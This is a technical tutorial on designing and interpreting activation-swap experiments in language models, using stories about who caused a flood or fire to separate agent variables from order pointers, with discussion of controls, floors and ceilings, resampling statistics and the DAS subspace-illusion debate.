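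The opening sentence introduces another possible explanation, because people and towns now have an order too. If Nora came first in both lists, a pointer to the first town would also give "Leeds". The story includes Vera, who causes no accident, so that this pointer predicts a town that no other explanation predicts. A direct pointer to Nora's name still predicts "Leeds", so this test doesn't replace the test with the missing name.

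Both stories should end with a question about the town. If the source ended with "Who caused the fire?", its last token would also carry the request for a name, and an answer of "Nora" might come from that request. But the model may handle questions about towns and names differently, so success with towns at one layer doesn't prove that the same layer holds an agent variable when the question is about a name.

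Swaps inside the story avoid this problem. If a researcher copies a vector at the word "flooded", before any question, either question can follow the same edited story. Suppose Nora caused the flood in the base story and Paul caused it in the source story. If the copied vector holds the agent, the answer to "Who caused the flood?" should be "Paul", and the answer to "Where does that person live?" should be Paul's town in the base story.

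Nobody seems to have run this test on agents in stories, but a study of factual recall offers a close parallel. Merin (2026, *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*) had Qwen2.5-7B complete prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The model needs the country to find the capital but never writes the country's name. When Merin replaced the whole vector at the city's name with one from another prompt, the model gave the other country's capital in 85% of 1,038 pairs. That swap also transfers information about the city, so Merin then replaced only the part of the vector that distinguishes countries. This produced the other capital 79 percentage points more often than replacing a random part of the same size.

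The country therefore works as an intermediate value, distinct from the answer. But the result depended on the token. At the last token of the prompt, a simple classifier could identify the country with 92–100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards, yet replacing the country there had no effect, and neither did replacing the whole vector. The town question could fail at the last token for the same reason, even in a model that computes the agent elsewhere.

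A model can also use the information at a site for one kind of question but not another. In a study of how models keep track of several entities, *Slot Machines* (2026) found that their representations of an earlier entity did not seem to support general questions about that entity alone, as opposed to questions relating two entities. If a swap changes the agent's name but not the town, the site may hold just the answer word, or it may hold the agent in a form that the model doesn't use for the town question. An answer of "Hull" would favour the answer word, while an unchanged "York" would be consistent with both explanations.

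The edited story also needs a question whose answer should stay the same, such as "Which room flooded?" *MIB* includes such questions in its tests on RAVEL, a set of questions about a city's country, continent and language. A swap aimed at the country should change the answer about the country but not the answers about the continent or language. Half of the base prompts ask about the attribute that the swap targets and half about another.

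Copying the whole vector scored 53–62% at its best layer, depending on the attribute and model. Swapping only a part of the vector that training had fitted to the attribute scored 64–85%. If a swap in the flood story changes the agent's name and town but also moves the flood from the cellar to the kitchen, it has transferred more than the agent.

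## Symmetric designs: both directions, every order, every role

Even if every explanation predicts a different answer for a story pair, that pair has only one base story, one set of names and one order of events, and these details could determine the result. Symmetric designs prevent this, but "symmetric" can mean three different procedures.

| Procedure | What it exposes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
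| Two-way test: each story serves as base and as source | A favoured name or default answer | Order of mention; the answer word |
| Rotation: names, accidents and sentence orders each fill every place | Effects tied to one name, accident or place | Any confound within a single pair |
| Two-sided exchange: both agents' vectors change in the same base run | Damage that favours one agent | Order of mention |

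### Running each pair both ways

Li and colleagues call two inputs interchange-consistent if a swap gives the predicted answer whichever input is the base. If the hypothesis has several variables, this must hold for each variable.

The share of consistent pairs can distinguish cases that have the same swap accuracy. In the example of Paul and Silas, where the swap worked in only one direction, swap accuracy is 50% and no pair is consistent. A site that transfers the agent in both directions for half of the pairs and in neither direction for the rest also scores 50%, but half of its pairs are consistent. In general, if swap accuracy over both directions is a, the share of consistent pairs can be anything from max(0, 2a − 1) to a.

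Li and colleagues tested whether Gemma-2-2B-Instruct finds an answer by the position of the relevant fact in a list of ten. Only 24% of pairs were consistent, which would correspond to a swap accuracy of about 49% if the two directions failed independently.

Reversing a confounded pair does not remove the confound. In the original flood pair, copying from the base story into the source story should produce "Nora" whether the site holds the agent, the answer word, or a pointer to the first fact. The pointer leads to "Nora" because she lights the stove in the first sentence of the source story. The three explanations predict the same answer in both directions.

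Some researchers compare shifts in the output instead of whole answers. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) reports swaps in audio-language models, which take sound as well as text. Swapping at the answer position shifted the output in opposite ways for the two directions, but swapping all positions at once did not consistently do so. Opposite shifts are encouraging, but damage can also cause them, as it did for Paul and Silas.

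When a swap has different effects in the two directions, the answer words may be causing the difference. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes swaps on 160 pairs, in which the outputs of two late layers had large effects that depended on the direction. All of these effects involved the model's prediction of the word "short". If "Paul" is always the source's answer in one direction and "Nora" in the other, the researcher can't tell whether a difference comes from the direction or the name.

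### Losing one answer and gaining another

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two tests that may look like mirror images. A restoring test copies activity from a run with the right answer into a run without it, to see whether that activity is sufficient to bring the answer back. A disrupting test copies in the opposite direction, to see whether the activity is necessary to keep the answer. The results can differ when an answer depends on two parts of the model:

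| What the answer needs | Restoring one part | Disrupting one part |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | No effect | The answer breaks |
| Either part | The answer returns | No effect |

Both arrangements occur in language models. One attention head may need another's output, and backup heads can take over when a main head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. They also note that restoring a late component doesn't show that earlier ones are unnecessary, because the copied activity already includes what the earlier ones contributed.

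Both flood stories are complete and have a right answer, so each swap is a restoring test for one story's answer and a disrupting test for the other's. The disrupting test counts swaps that lose the base answer, and the restoring test counts swaps that gain the predicted one. With two people in the story, these counts are nearly the same. With four, a swap can lose "Omar" without gaining the predicted name, so both counts are worth reporting.

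A base run that lacks the information gives a cleaner restoring test. Prakash and colleagues asked about a character who wasn't in the base story, so the right answer was "unknown". They then copied vectors from a source story that did include the character, and looked for swaps that changed "unknown" to a drink such as "beer". The base run has no competing answer to override, and damage alone is less likely to produce the right drink.

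Large differences between restoring and disrupting are easy to overinterpret. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, sampled many answers to the same prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B and copied vectors between correct and incorrect runs. At the best layer for each direction, copying from an incorrect run spoiled 87.5% of correct answers, but copying from a correct run repaired only 33.3% of incorrect ones. Akarlar concludes that it is easy for the model to go wrong and hard for it to recover.

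However, the unaltered model was correct in only 10.4% of samples, so a disturbance that merely returned it to its usual behaviour would also spoil most correct answers. Akarlar's controls, such as copying from a different prompt, tested only the repairing direction, where they succeeded 12.5% of the time. With 24 trials per condition, the experiment gives fair evidence that repair can work, but the size of the asymmetry is uncertain.

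### Matched words or noise

Some early experiments corrupted a prompt's key words with random noise instead of using a second story, then restored activity from a run on the clean prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared this with symmetric token replacement, which replaces a key word with a related one that has the same number of tokens. "Symmetric" means that the altered prompt is as ordinary as the original, so either can serve as the base.

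They used 145 pairs of factual prompts with GPT-2 XL and restored part of the computation in five neighbouring layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak nearly vanished with matched words. Across the settings they tried, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with matched words. Matched words gave the sharper peak in some arithmetic tasks, so they don't conclude that noise always exaggerates the effect.

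Their experiments on sentences like the one about Mary and John suggest why the methods disagree. Certain heads in GPT-2 small copy a name into the answer, and on ordinary sentences they gave the right name 58% of their attention. Matched replacement preserved this pattern but swapped the names' roles. Noise split the heads' attention between the names, at 26% and 21%. Restoring the earlier heads that direct their attention recovered the full logit difference with matched words but only about half with noise. The noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information.

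The strength of the noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly weaker noise, the model can sometimes still answer correctly.

Zhang and Nanda recommend matched words wherever possible, and noise only when no comparable word exists or the tokens can't be aligned. More recent work follows similar rules:

- *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), on models that produce mathematical formulas, avoids noise and uses activity from related symbols or averages over alternatives.
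- *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) limits swaps to replaced or misspelled words and excludes examples whose token counts differ.
- *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on *MIB* in which every input has a fixed counterfactual partner, so that all entrants face the same pairs.

Another drawback of noise for stories is that the corrupted prompt has no answer of its own, so Zhang and Nanda had to take one from the matched prompt to calculate a logit difference. Adding noise to "Nora" could show that her name matters, but it can't make an order pointer and an agent variable predict different names.

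A well-matched pair can also keep the same word at the swapped site. Li and Webb paired ABA and ABB sequences that ended in the same token, so an effect at that token had to come from its role in the pattern. They also found an effect at the last token of the prompt, but they did not treat it as clear evidence about the rule because the words there differed between the two inputs.

### Rotating names and places

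Zhou rotated four people and four foods through lists of four facts. For each set of words, he used:

- 4 arrangements, so that every person appeared in every place;
- 4 assignments of foods to people, so that every food did too;
- 12 changes of target, from each of the four facts to each of the other three.

That makes 4 × 4 × 12 = 192 cases per set of words. With 64 sets, there were 12,288 cases for each model and each kind of edit.

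Rotation matters especially when the researcher averages vectors, as Zhou did. Suppose that the people are A, B, C and D, and that each name adds its own vector. Moving from the first fact to the second changes the name from A to B in one arrangement, and from B to C, C to D and D to A in the others. The names' contributions then cancel:

(B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C) + (A − D) = 0

Only the change from the first place to the second remains, because it is common to all four arrangements. This is also why the gender signal survived in his two-person lists, where a woman always came first.

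Without rotation, the person named in the question and the fact's place in the text coincide, so Zhou used only rotated texts to compare how much each explained of the variation in the last token's vector within a set of words. In the first layer, the person accounted for 93–99% of the variation. At the layers he edited, the person accounted for essentially none of it, while the fact's place accounted for 64% in Qwen, 22% in Gemma and 44% in Llama.

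Results from a single arrangement can also be unrepresentative. In one fixed arrangement, his averaged vectors produced the predicted answer in 55.5% of cases in Qwen, 44.3% in Gemma and 25.8% in Llama. Over the full rotation, the figures were 84.1%, 53.9% and 36.2%. The arrangement may not fully explain the difference, because the fixed-arrangement test also covered only four of the twelve changes.

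Zhou's rotation is cyclic: each new arrangement moves the people along by one place, and whoever reaches the end goes back to the start. Every person fills every place, but B still comes directly after A in three of the four arrangements. If neighbouring facts interfere with each other, this rotation won't average the interference out. Another set of four orders does better:

| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
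|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

In this design, each person appears once in every place and comes directly after each other person exactly once. Twelve of the 24 possible orders are enough to balance every pair of people over every pair of places. Zhou later fitted his predictions on twelve such orders and tested them on the other twelve.

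A large number of cases can make a result look more certain than it is. The 192 cases in each set share the same words, so they aren't independent. Zhou calculated his margins of error by resampling whole sets of words, which gave 84.1% ± 2.0 points for Qwen. Treating all 12,288 cases as independent would have given about ± 0.6 points.

### The flood story in full

Versions of the flood story differ in who caused the flood, which accident comes first, and which accident the question asks about, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 prompts. Across these prompts, each person causes each accident equally often, and each person and each accident comes first equally often.

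Pairing every base prompt with every source prompt gives 8 × 8 = 64 cells. The table groups them by how the source differs from the base, with eight cells in each row. It shows the answer each explanation predicts after a swap at the last token.

| What differs in the source | Agent or answer word | Order pointer | Event in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Agents | Changes | Stays | Stays |
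| Sentence order | Stays | Changes | Stays |
| Agents and sentence order | Changes | Changes | Stays |
| Question | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Agents and question | Stays | Changes | Changes |
| Sentence order and question | Changes | Stays | Changes |
| All three | Stays | Stays | Changes |

The original flood pair belongs to the fourth row. A site with no effect leaves the answer unchanged in every row.

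Any two columns agree in exactly four of the eight rows. A perfect order pointer therefore scores 50% against the agent hypothesis, as does a site that holds only the event in the question or has no effect at all. Balance prevents any rival from getting a high total score, but it does not remove the confound from any individual pair. For every pair in the fourth row, for example, the order pointer still makes the same prediction as the agent hypothesis.

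The separate rows also distinguish a working pointer from a site that does nothing, because a pointer changes the answer in four of them.

The 64 cells can reveal more specific problems, such as a swap that succeeds only when the predicted answer is "Paul", but they need enough data. Twenty sets of names would give 1,280 swaps, or 20 per cell and 160 per row. If the true success rate were 50%, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points for a cell and 8 for a row, and wider if swaps that share names tend to succeed or fail together. It therefore makes sense to publish every cell but base conclusions on patterns across several. In the eight cells where the source is identical to the base, the swap should change nothing, so these cells are useful for checking the code.

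Full crossing doesn't separate the agent from the answer word, because they share a column, and it doesn't separate either of them from gender. Using new names in the source story, as in the story of Omar and Vera, would at least distinguish a copied name from the order pointer in every row.

### Exchanging both agents at once

So far, each swap has replaced the vector at one token, but a researcher can also edit both agents in the same run. This matters if the model answers by matching the marks, or binding IDs, that Feng and Steinhardt described.

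Suppose that in the base story, Nora and the flood have mark 1, and Paul and the fire have mark 2. These are the predicted answers after an edit to the people's marks:

| Edit | Nora's mark | Paul's mark | What did Nora cause? | What did Paul cause? | Who caused the flood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | Flood | Fire | Nora |
| Nora only | 2 | 2 | Fire | Fire | No match |
| Both | 2 | 1 | Fire | Flood | Paul |

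If the researcher changes only Nora's mark, both people are marked as having caused the fire and nobody as having caused the flood. Asking only what Nora caused would miss this problem, and the edit would look completely successful. No one matches the question "Who caused the flood?", so the answer may depend on which name the model tends to output.

Feng and Steinhardt deliberately produced a similar confusion. When they gave two people the same mark, and their two countries the same mark as well, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. In the exchange described earlier, accuracy had fallen almost to zero. Random vectors of the same length left it at 97% or higher, so the direction of the edit mattered, not just its size.

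In a two-person story, an edit that only damages the model could still change a single answer, so accuracy far below chance is much stronger evidence of a swap. Damage that makes the model favour "Paul" can't also change its answer from "Paul" to "Nora" when the question is about the other accident. Asking both questions after the same edit therefore makes up for much of the weakness of having only two agents.

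The exchange also worked when the task required an extra step of reasoning. Feng and Steinhardt had LLaMA-65B work out each person's city and then look up the favourite colour of whoever lived there. Exchanging either the people's marks or the countries' marks lowered accuracy from 73–79% to 24–28%. Exchanging both restored it to 71–77%, as the matching account predicts.

The researcher needs to exchange only the marks, because exchanging the whole vectors at "Nora" and "Paul" moves each mark along with its name and leaves the matches the same. One way is to add and subtract the average difference between the marks, as Feng and Steinhardt did. Another is to copy "Nora" onto "Nora" and "Paul" onto "Paul" from a source with the sentences reversed, while keeping the vectors at later story tokens at their base-run values.

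*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) warns that average differences may underestimate the mechanism if the marks don't combine by addition, are spread over several parts of the vector, or change form between layers. A failed exchange is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one.

Nor can the exchange separate binding from order of mention, because the model may assign the marks in that order.

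The test is more specific with three people. Suppose Ines causes a crash in a third sentence, so she and the crash both have mark 3. The researcher can move each person's mark forward by one, so that Nora gets 2, Paul gets 3 and Ines gets 1. The flood still has mark 1, so the answer to "Who caused the flood?" should become "Ines". If the accidents' marks move forward instead, the flood gets mark 2 and the answer should become "Paul". With only two people, both edits predict the same name. Feng and Steinhardt ran shifts of this kind on lists of three people, and the answers moved as predicted in most of their tasks, more reliably in larger models. But their questions named a person and asked for an attribute, so it is unclear whether the same shifts would work when the answer is the agent's name.

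## Controls that show what a swap rate is worth

Over the full rotation of names and foods, Zhou's averaged vectors gave the predicted answer in 53.9% of cases in Gemma. How strong that result is depends on how often the same answer appears when the edit carries none of the hypothesised information (the floor), and on how often a suitable edit at that site can produce it (the ceiling).

The four-accident pair can provide both numbers. The base story's answer is "Omar", and an order pointer from the source story predicts "Ines", who caused the crash. Each control below measures how often the model answers "Ines".

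| Control | How to build it | What it rules out | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Add a random vector as long as the change made by the swap | Any disturbance of that size would do | "Ines" more often than with no edit |
| Same question | Ask the source story who caused the outage, which is fourth in both stories | Any vector from another story would do | A rate near the main swap's |
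| No facts | Take the change between the two questions without a story, and add it to the base run | The wording of the question is enough | A rate near the main swap's |
| Unrelated position | Copy the vector at a token that should hold nothing relevant | Any token of the source would do | A rate near the main swap's |
| Ceiling | Ask the base story who caused the crash, and copy that vector into the run about the outage | The site can't change the answer | A low rate |

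### Finding the floor

The random direction is the easiest control to pass. In Zhou's main test, it gave the predicted answer in at most about one of 12,288 cases (0.01%). Vectors in these models have thousands of entries, so a random direction hardly overlaps with the few directions that matter. Three directions for order of mention accounted for 33–69% of the change between two questions, depending on the model, while three random ones accounted for about 0.1%. A near-zero rate from this control shows only that the size of the edit doesn't explain the result.

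The random vector should be as long as the change (source vector minus base vector), not as long as the source vector. If a swap covers several token positions or layers, the change may be large at one and small at another. *RouteVerify* (2026), a study of how models verify reasoning steps, therefore matched the length separately at each position and layer.

A model may give the predicted answer without any edit, so a floor above zero doesn't necessarily show that the random direction had an effect. In one of Zhou's tests with rearranged facts, Qwen gave the predicted answer in 5.7% of cases with random directions, but it also did so in 6.4% of cases with no edit, because it sometimes named what a person carried when asked what they ate. The rate without any edit is therefore worth reporting next to the floor.

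A source with the same question as the base is a harder control, because it brings in a real vector from a different text. In Zhou's whole-vector swaps, this control produced the predicted answer in 1.7% of cases in Qwen, 13.9% in Gemma and 6.1% in Llama, compared with 80.9%, 72.0% and 51.3% for the main swap. The main swap's rate was higher for all 16 sets of source words, by at least 68.0 points in Qwen, 50.2 in Gemma and 38.5 in Llama, so a few unusual sources can't explain the result.

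Gemma's 13.9% is high enough to matter. These lists had four facts, so each question had three possible wrong answers. If the other two came up as often as the predicted one, about 42% of the control swaps gave a wrong fact. In a two-person story, the only wrong name is the predicted one, so every such error would match the prediction.

For the control without facts, Zhou scaled all the directions to the same length and added them to the last token. The table shows how often this produced the predicted answer.

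| Text used to calculate the direction | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and question | 71.3% | 41.7% | 10.3% |
| Question alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Names in the same order, and question | 2.5% | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| Names shuffled, and question | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Directions without the facts had a swap rate of at most 3.9%, but in Llama that is more than a third of the rate for directions with the facts. Shuffling the names removed nearly all of this effect, so it probably came from the order of the names rather than the names themselves.

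A good unrelated position for the control swap is one where the vectors differ between the two runs about as much as they do at the tested site. A token before the first difference between the stories has the same vector in both runs, so swapping it has no effect. The token right after a name is also a poor choice, because it may contain information about the name. If a swap at the unrelated position works as well as one at the tested site, the researcher can't claim to have found where the model keeps the information.

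### The ceiling and the scaled rate

Zhou's ceiling is the success rate when the last token gets the model's own vector for the target question. Even this swap can fail, because the words of the original question stay in place. His test with rearranged facts used the same ceiling.

The scaled rate places a result between the floor and the ceiling:

scaled rate = (rate − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

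A value of 0 means that the swap did no better than the control, and 1 means that it did as well as the base's own vector. These are the figures for Zhou's averaged vectors:

| | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Floor (random directions) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ceiling | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |
| Scaled rate | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

The ceilings here are high and similar, so scaling changes little, but it can reverse a comparison elsewhere. For changes of person in the rearranged texts, Llama's swap rate of 15.7% divided by the ceiling of 29.8% gives a scaled rate of 0.53, which is higher than its scaled rate of 0.39 in the main test.

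The scaled rate also depends on the choice of floor. For the whole-vector swaps in Gemma, where the ceiling was about 96%, the scaled rate would be 0.75 with a floor of zero, but it is 0.71 with the 13.9% floor from the same-question control. The stricter floor is usually better because that control keeps almost everything about the swap except the information under test.

If the floor and ceiling are close together, the scaled rate is meaningless. After 17 billion training tokens, OLMo-2-7B answered 24.9% of Zhou's four-fact questions correctly, the rate expected from guessing. The averaged vectors produced the predicted answer in 16.3% of cases, compared with 16.0% for random directions (the floor) and 16.7% for the model's own vector for the target question (the ceiling). The scaled rate is 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43, slightly higher than Llama's 0.39, although the edit had essentially no effect.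 Papers should print the floor and ceiling alongside the scaled rate.

A high ceiling doesn't show what information the site holds. At layer 23 in Gemma, the ceiling was 96% even though Zhou's averaged vectors never worked there. By that layer, the last token's vector already carried much of the answer's content.

Some predictions also have no ceiling of this kind. If the predicted answer is "Vera" and she isn't in the base story, no question about that story would lead the model to name her.

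### 384 swaps on 16 pairs

An experiment from October 2026 shows that a rate of zero can be hard to interpret. In *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, Zhang and Lu (2026) studied models that take images as well as text. Qwen3.5-9B correctly counted the objects in a scene in 100 of 160 cases. In 50 of those 100, it then gave the wrong count after two described changes, such as adding two cabinets and then three more. Giving it the starting count in words corrected all 50.

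To find out whether the model stores the count between the two changes, Zhang and Lu used text-only puzzles about a number:

- **Base:** start at 10, set the number to 2, then add 3. The answer is 5.
- **Source:** start at 10, add 2, then remove 1. The intermediate value is 12 and the answer is 11.

If the copied vector holds the intermediate value, the base run should add 3 to 12 and answer 15, which is not the answer to either puzzle. The test covered 16 such pairs at eight layers and three token positions, for a total of 384 swaps. None gave the predicted answer.

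The 384 swaps are repeated tests of the same 16 pairs, and the pairs come from only ten families of puzzle, as Zhang and Lu point out. Suppose the swap works in some share *p* of all such pairs, at one or more of the sites tested. The chance that *n* independent pairs all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that zero successes leave plausible:

| What counts as independent | *n* | Largest plausible share |
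|---|---|---|
| Each swap | 384 | 0.8% |
| Each pair | 16 | 17% |
| Each puzzle family | 10 | 26% |

The bootstrap, the usual method for calculating intervals, would hide this uncertainty. It resamples the results with replacement and measures how much the rate varies. If every result is zero, every new sample is also zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Zhang and Lu warn that this gives no certainty about other puzzles.

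When the results do vary, resampling whole word sets, as Zhou did, avoids counting cases that reuse the same words as independent evidence. His 12,288 cases for Qwen gave only as much precision as about 1,300 independent ones. Adding new words would have helped more than adding arrangements of the same words. For whole-vector swaps, he resampled the source and base word sets separately, because an unusual set on either side affects many pairs. The same procedure works for a scaled rate if each new sample includes the floor and ceiling.

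The controls in this experiment are easy to misread, because each had its own predicted answer:

| Swap | Gave its own predicted answer | Left the answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Main swap | 0 of 384 | 371 of 384 |
| Source chosen at random | 16 of 112 | 111 of 112 |
| Source with the same final answer but another intermediate value | 8 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Unrelated position | 0 of 128 | 128 of 128 |
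| Source identical to the base | 112 of 128 | 128 of 128 |

Only one of the 112 swaps from a random source changed the model's answer, but 16 counted as successes, compared with none for the main swap. In at least 15 of those 16, the model's existing answer already matched the prediction. Copying a run into itself scores 88% for the same reason. A control can serve as a floor only if the researcher scores it against the answer predicted for the main swap, as Zhou did.

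None of these controls provides a ceiling for the swap rate. The answer stayed the same in at least 96% of swaps in every condition, so replacing one vector at these tokens may be too weak to change it. The result is evidence against the idea that a single vector at one of these sites carries the intermediate value, and Zhang and Lu claim no more than that. It doesn't show that the model has no such value.

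### Stories the model gets wrong

*MIB* keeps only pairs where the model answers both stories correctly before the swap. If the model answers 80% of stories correctly and its mistakes are independent, this filter removes 36% of pairs. It also limits the result to stories the model answers correctly, because a swap gives no evidence about prompts outside the tested distribution, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress.

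Filtering out the examples a model gets wrong can also unbalance a dataset in which every combination was equally frequent. If the model makes more mistakes about rare names, or about accidents in the middle of a list, the remaining examples will include too many common names and too many first and last accidents.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model understood the story, because it may have guessed. A model that guesses at random between two names answers both stories in a pair correctly a quarter of the time. With four names, this falls to one in sixteen.

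Zhou kept every case and counted wrong, incomplete and unrecognisable answers as failures. Mistakes about the target question therefore also lower the ceiling, so the scaled rate partly corrects for them. Dropping unrecognisable answers could have changed the results considerably. After whole-vector swaps at Gemma's final layer, 8.2% of outputs were the source's complete answer and 87.1% were unrecognisable. Dropping the unrecognisable outputs would have raised the 8.2% to about 64%.

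Some pairs lack a control for technical reasons, such as the lack of a suitable source. In *RouteVerify*, one swap was possible for 278 of 290 pairs, but its control with a matched outside source was possible for only 265. *RouteVerify* compared the two only on pairs that had both, and never counted a missing swap as zero. For stories, it seems best to report the rate over all pairs and over correctly answered pairs, along with how many pairs were lost from each combination of name, accident and order.

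### Sites found by training

The controls above assume that the researcher chose the site before measuring its success. Trying many sites and reporting the best one inflates the result. In a second experiment, Zhang and Lu copied vectors from runs that included the correct starting count into runs that had failed. The control vectors came from runs where the same number appeared as an unrelated bookkeeping entry. Of 32 combinations of layer and token, one raised the probability of the right answer by clearly more than the control, and about one would do so by chance. On a separate set of scenes, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero, and the swap corrected none of 17 wrong answers.

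*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) describes a stricter split, in which the researchers chose their sites on 128 questions from one dataset and tested them on 512 from another. They also required the effects in both directions to have the same signs as before.

Training makes the search much larger. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a direction in the vector until swaps along it give the predicted answers as often as possible. Each swap replaces only the part of the base vector that lies along this direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a swap can succeed through a route the model doesn't normally use.

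They illustrated this with a tiny network that copies its input. It has three hidden units, of which the first and third equal the input and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it ignores the first. Suppose the direction is an equal mixture of the first two units:

| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
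| Source, input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base after the swap | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The swap reproduces the source's output exactly, even though unit 3, which normally carries the input to the output, hasn't changed. It does this by combining unit 1, which differs between the runs but has no effect on the output, with unit 2, which affects the output but never differs between ordinary runs. The difference in unit 1 then activates unit 2.

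In the conference version of their paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) used GPT-2 small and sentences like the one about Mary and John. They trained two directions meant to represent the order of the names, one in the residual stream and one in an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately.

| What the swap replaced | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers flipped |
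|---|---|---|
| MLP: trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: same direction without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: all of its hidden activity | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: same direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name scores higher than the right one on average. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks, but the one in the MLP fails both. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

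Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They showed that a direction everyone accepts can also fail the check. In the tiny network, swapping unit 3 alone gives the correct output of 5. Removing the part of that direction that the output does not depend on reduces the output to 1.8, so the check would wrongly reject the unit that carries the signal.

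They also read the 4.2% as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 small answers 91.6% of these sentences correctly. A percentage reduction in the lead can look impressive even when the model's behaviour hasn't changed. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead halves, but the model still gives the same answer. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so the two groups disagree much more about the interpretation than about the numbers.

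Wu and colleagues' strongest criticism is of another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction can pass the test by encoding only "give the source's answer". Wu and colleagues call for training on many examples and testing on different ones. The conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper, which Geiger also co-wrote, notes that the effect seems strongest when the training set is small.

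For stories, the researcher should therefore hold out accidents and sentence templates as well as names. Held-out data alone isn't enough, because the 46.7% reduction also came from a test set. Adding a comparison with a swap of the whole activity avoids the false alarm about unit 3, because swapping all three units also gives 5. For the same reason, the comparison would miss the problem with the mixed direction in the tiny network, so it works best for components that the model may not be using at all. Makelov and colleagues recommend training directions in the residual stream, where a swap is less likely to activate an unused route.

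## Reading partial transfer of an agent or an outcome

A swap can pass its controls and still give the predicted answer in only 40% of pairs. Transfer is also partial when the swap changes only part of the answer, or shifts the probabilities without changing the answer. The site may hold the agent in only some stories, or it may hold something that often coincides with the agent, or only part of what the model needs. Researchers can often distinguish these explanations by looking at the wrong answers, but not from swap accuracy. The first step is therefore to record the complete answer for every pair, along with the logit of every name in the story.

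| What happens | Possible causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| The swap works in some pairs only | A missing variable; a hypothesis that holds for some stories only | Group the pairs by success, then vary the suspected property alone |
| The answer is a third agent | A blurred order pointer; a favoured name | Move the pointer's target and see whether the wrong answers follow |
| The answer joins two answers | Only the first word transferred | Start the answer with that word in an unaltered run |
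| The agent moves and the outcome stays, or the reverse | The site holds only one of them; the swap copied only one | Ask about both after the same swap |
| Nothing moves | Half a reference; a second copy elsewhere; an irrelevant site | Swap each site alone, then both together |
| Probabilities shift and the answer stays | Weak transfer; a rise in every name; damage | Compare all the names, and compare the shift with the original lead |

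### Success in some pairs only

The easiest check is to split the results by each property the script varied: the names, the accidents, their order and the accident in the question. If no single property explains the failures, a method from Li and colleagues can find groups of stories without requiring a guess about what distinguishes them. It builds on their definition of a consistent pair as one where the swap works in both directions.

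1. Keep the stories that the model answers correctly, and swap every story with every other.
2. Draw a graph with a point for each story and a line between the two stories of each consistent pair.
3. Look for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs have a line. Finding the largest one exactly takes too long, so the search starts from each of the ten best-connected stories in turn. It keeps adding the story that leaves the group most densely connected, stops when any addition would take the group below 98%, and keeps the largest of the ten results.
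4. Set that group aside and search the rest. Whatever remains at the end forms a last group of failures.
5. Train a classifier to predict the group of a new story, and test it on stories that were not in the graph.

They applied this to their test of the position hypothesis on lists of ten facts, where only 24% of pairs were consistent. Among 512 prompts, with swaps at the last token in layer 15, the search found a dense group made up mostly of prompts about the first three facts and the last one (groups 0, 1, 2 and 9, numbered from 0).

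One classifier used only the position to select new prompts. Those prompts had a swap accuracy of 90%, and 81% of their pairs were consistent. A second classifier used features that a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks a vector into many simpler parts) extracted from the model's activity. The prompts it selected had a swap accuracy of 98%, and 97% of their pairs were consistent. Position therefore explains most of the pattern, but the model's vectors also contain other information that predicts where the swap works.

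A flood example shows how such groups can reveal a missing variable. Four versions of the story ask about the flood, with either Nora or Paul as its agent and either accident first. If a researcher tests the agent hypothesis at a site that holds only an order pointer, the graph splits into two groups, one in which Nora comes first and one in which Paul does. Every swap within a group gives the predicted answer and every swap between the groups fails, so 4 of the 12 possible swaps succeed, a swap accuracy of 33%. The split by who comes first is much more informative than the accuracy alone.

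Li and colleagues used failures between groups in the same way on their small model of "(A and B) or C". The groups differed in whether "A and B" was true, so the researchers added the truth of "A and B" as a variable, found a site for it, and repeated the procedure to separate A from B.

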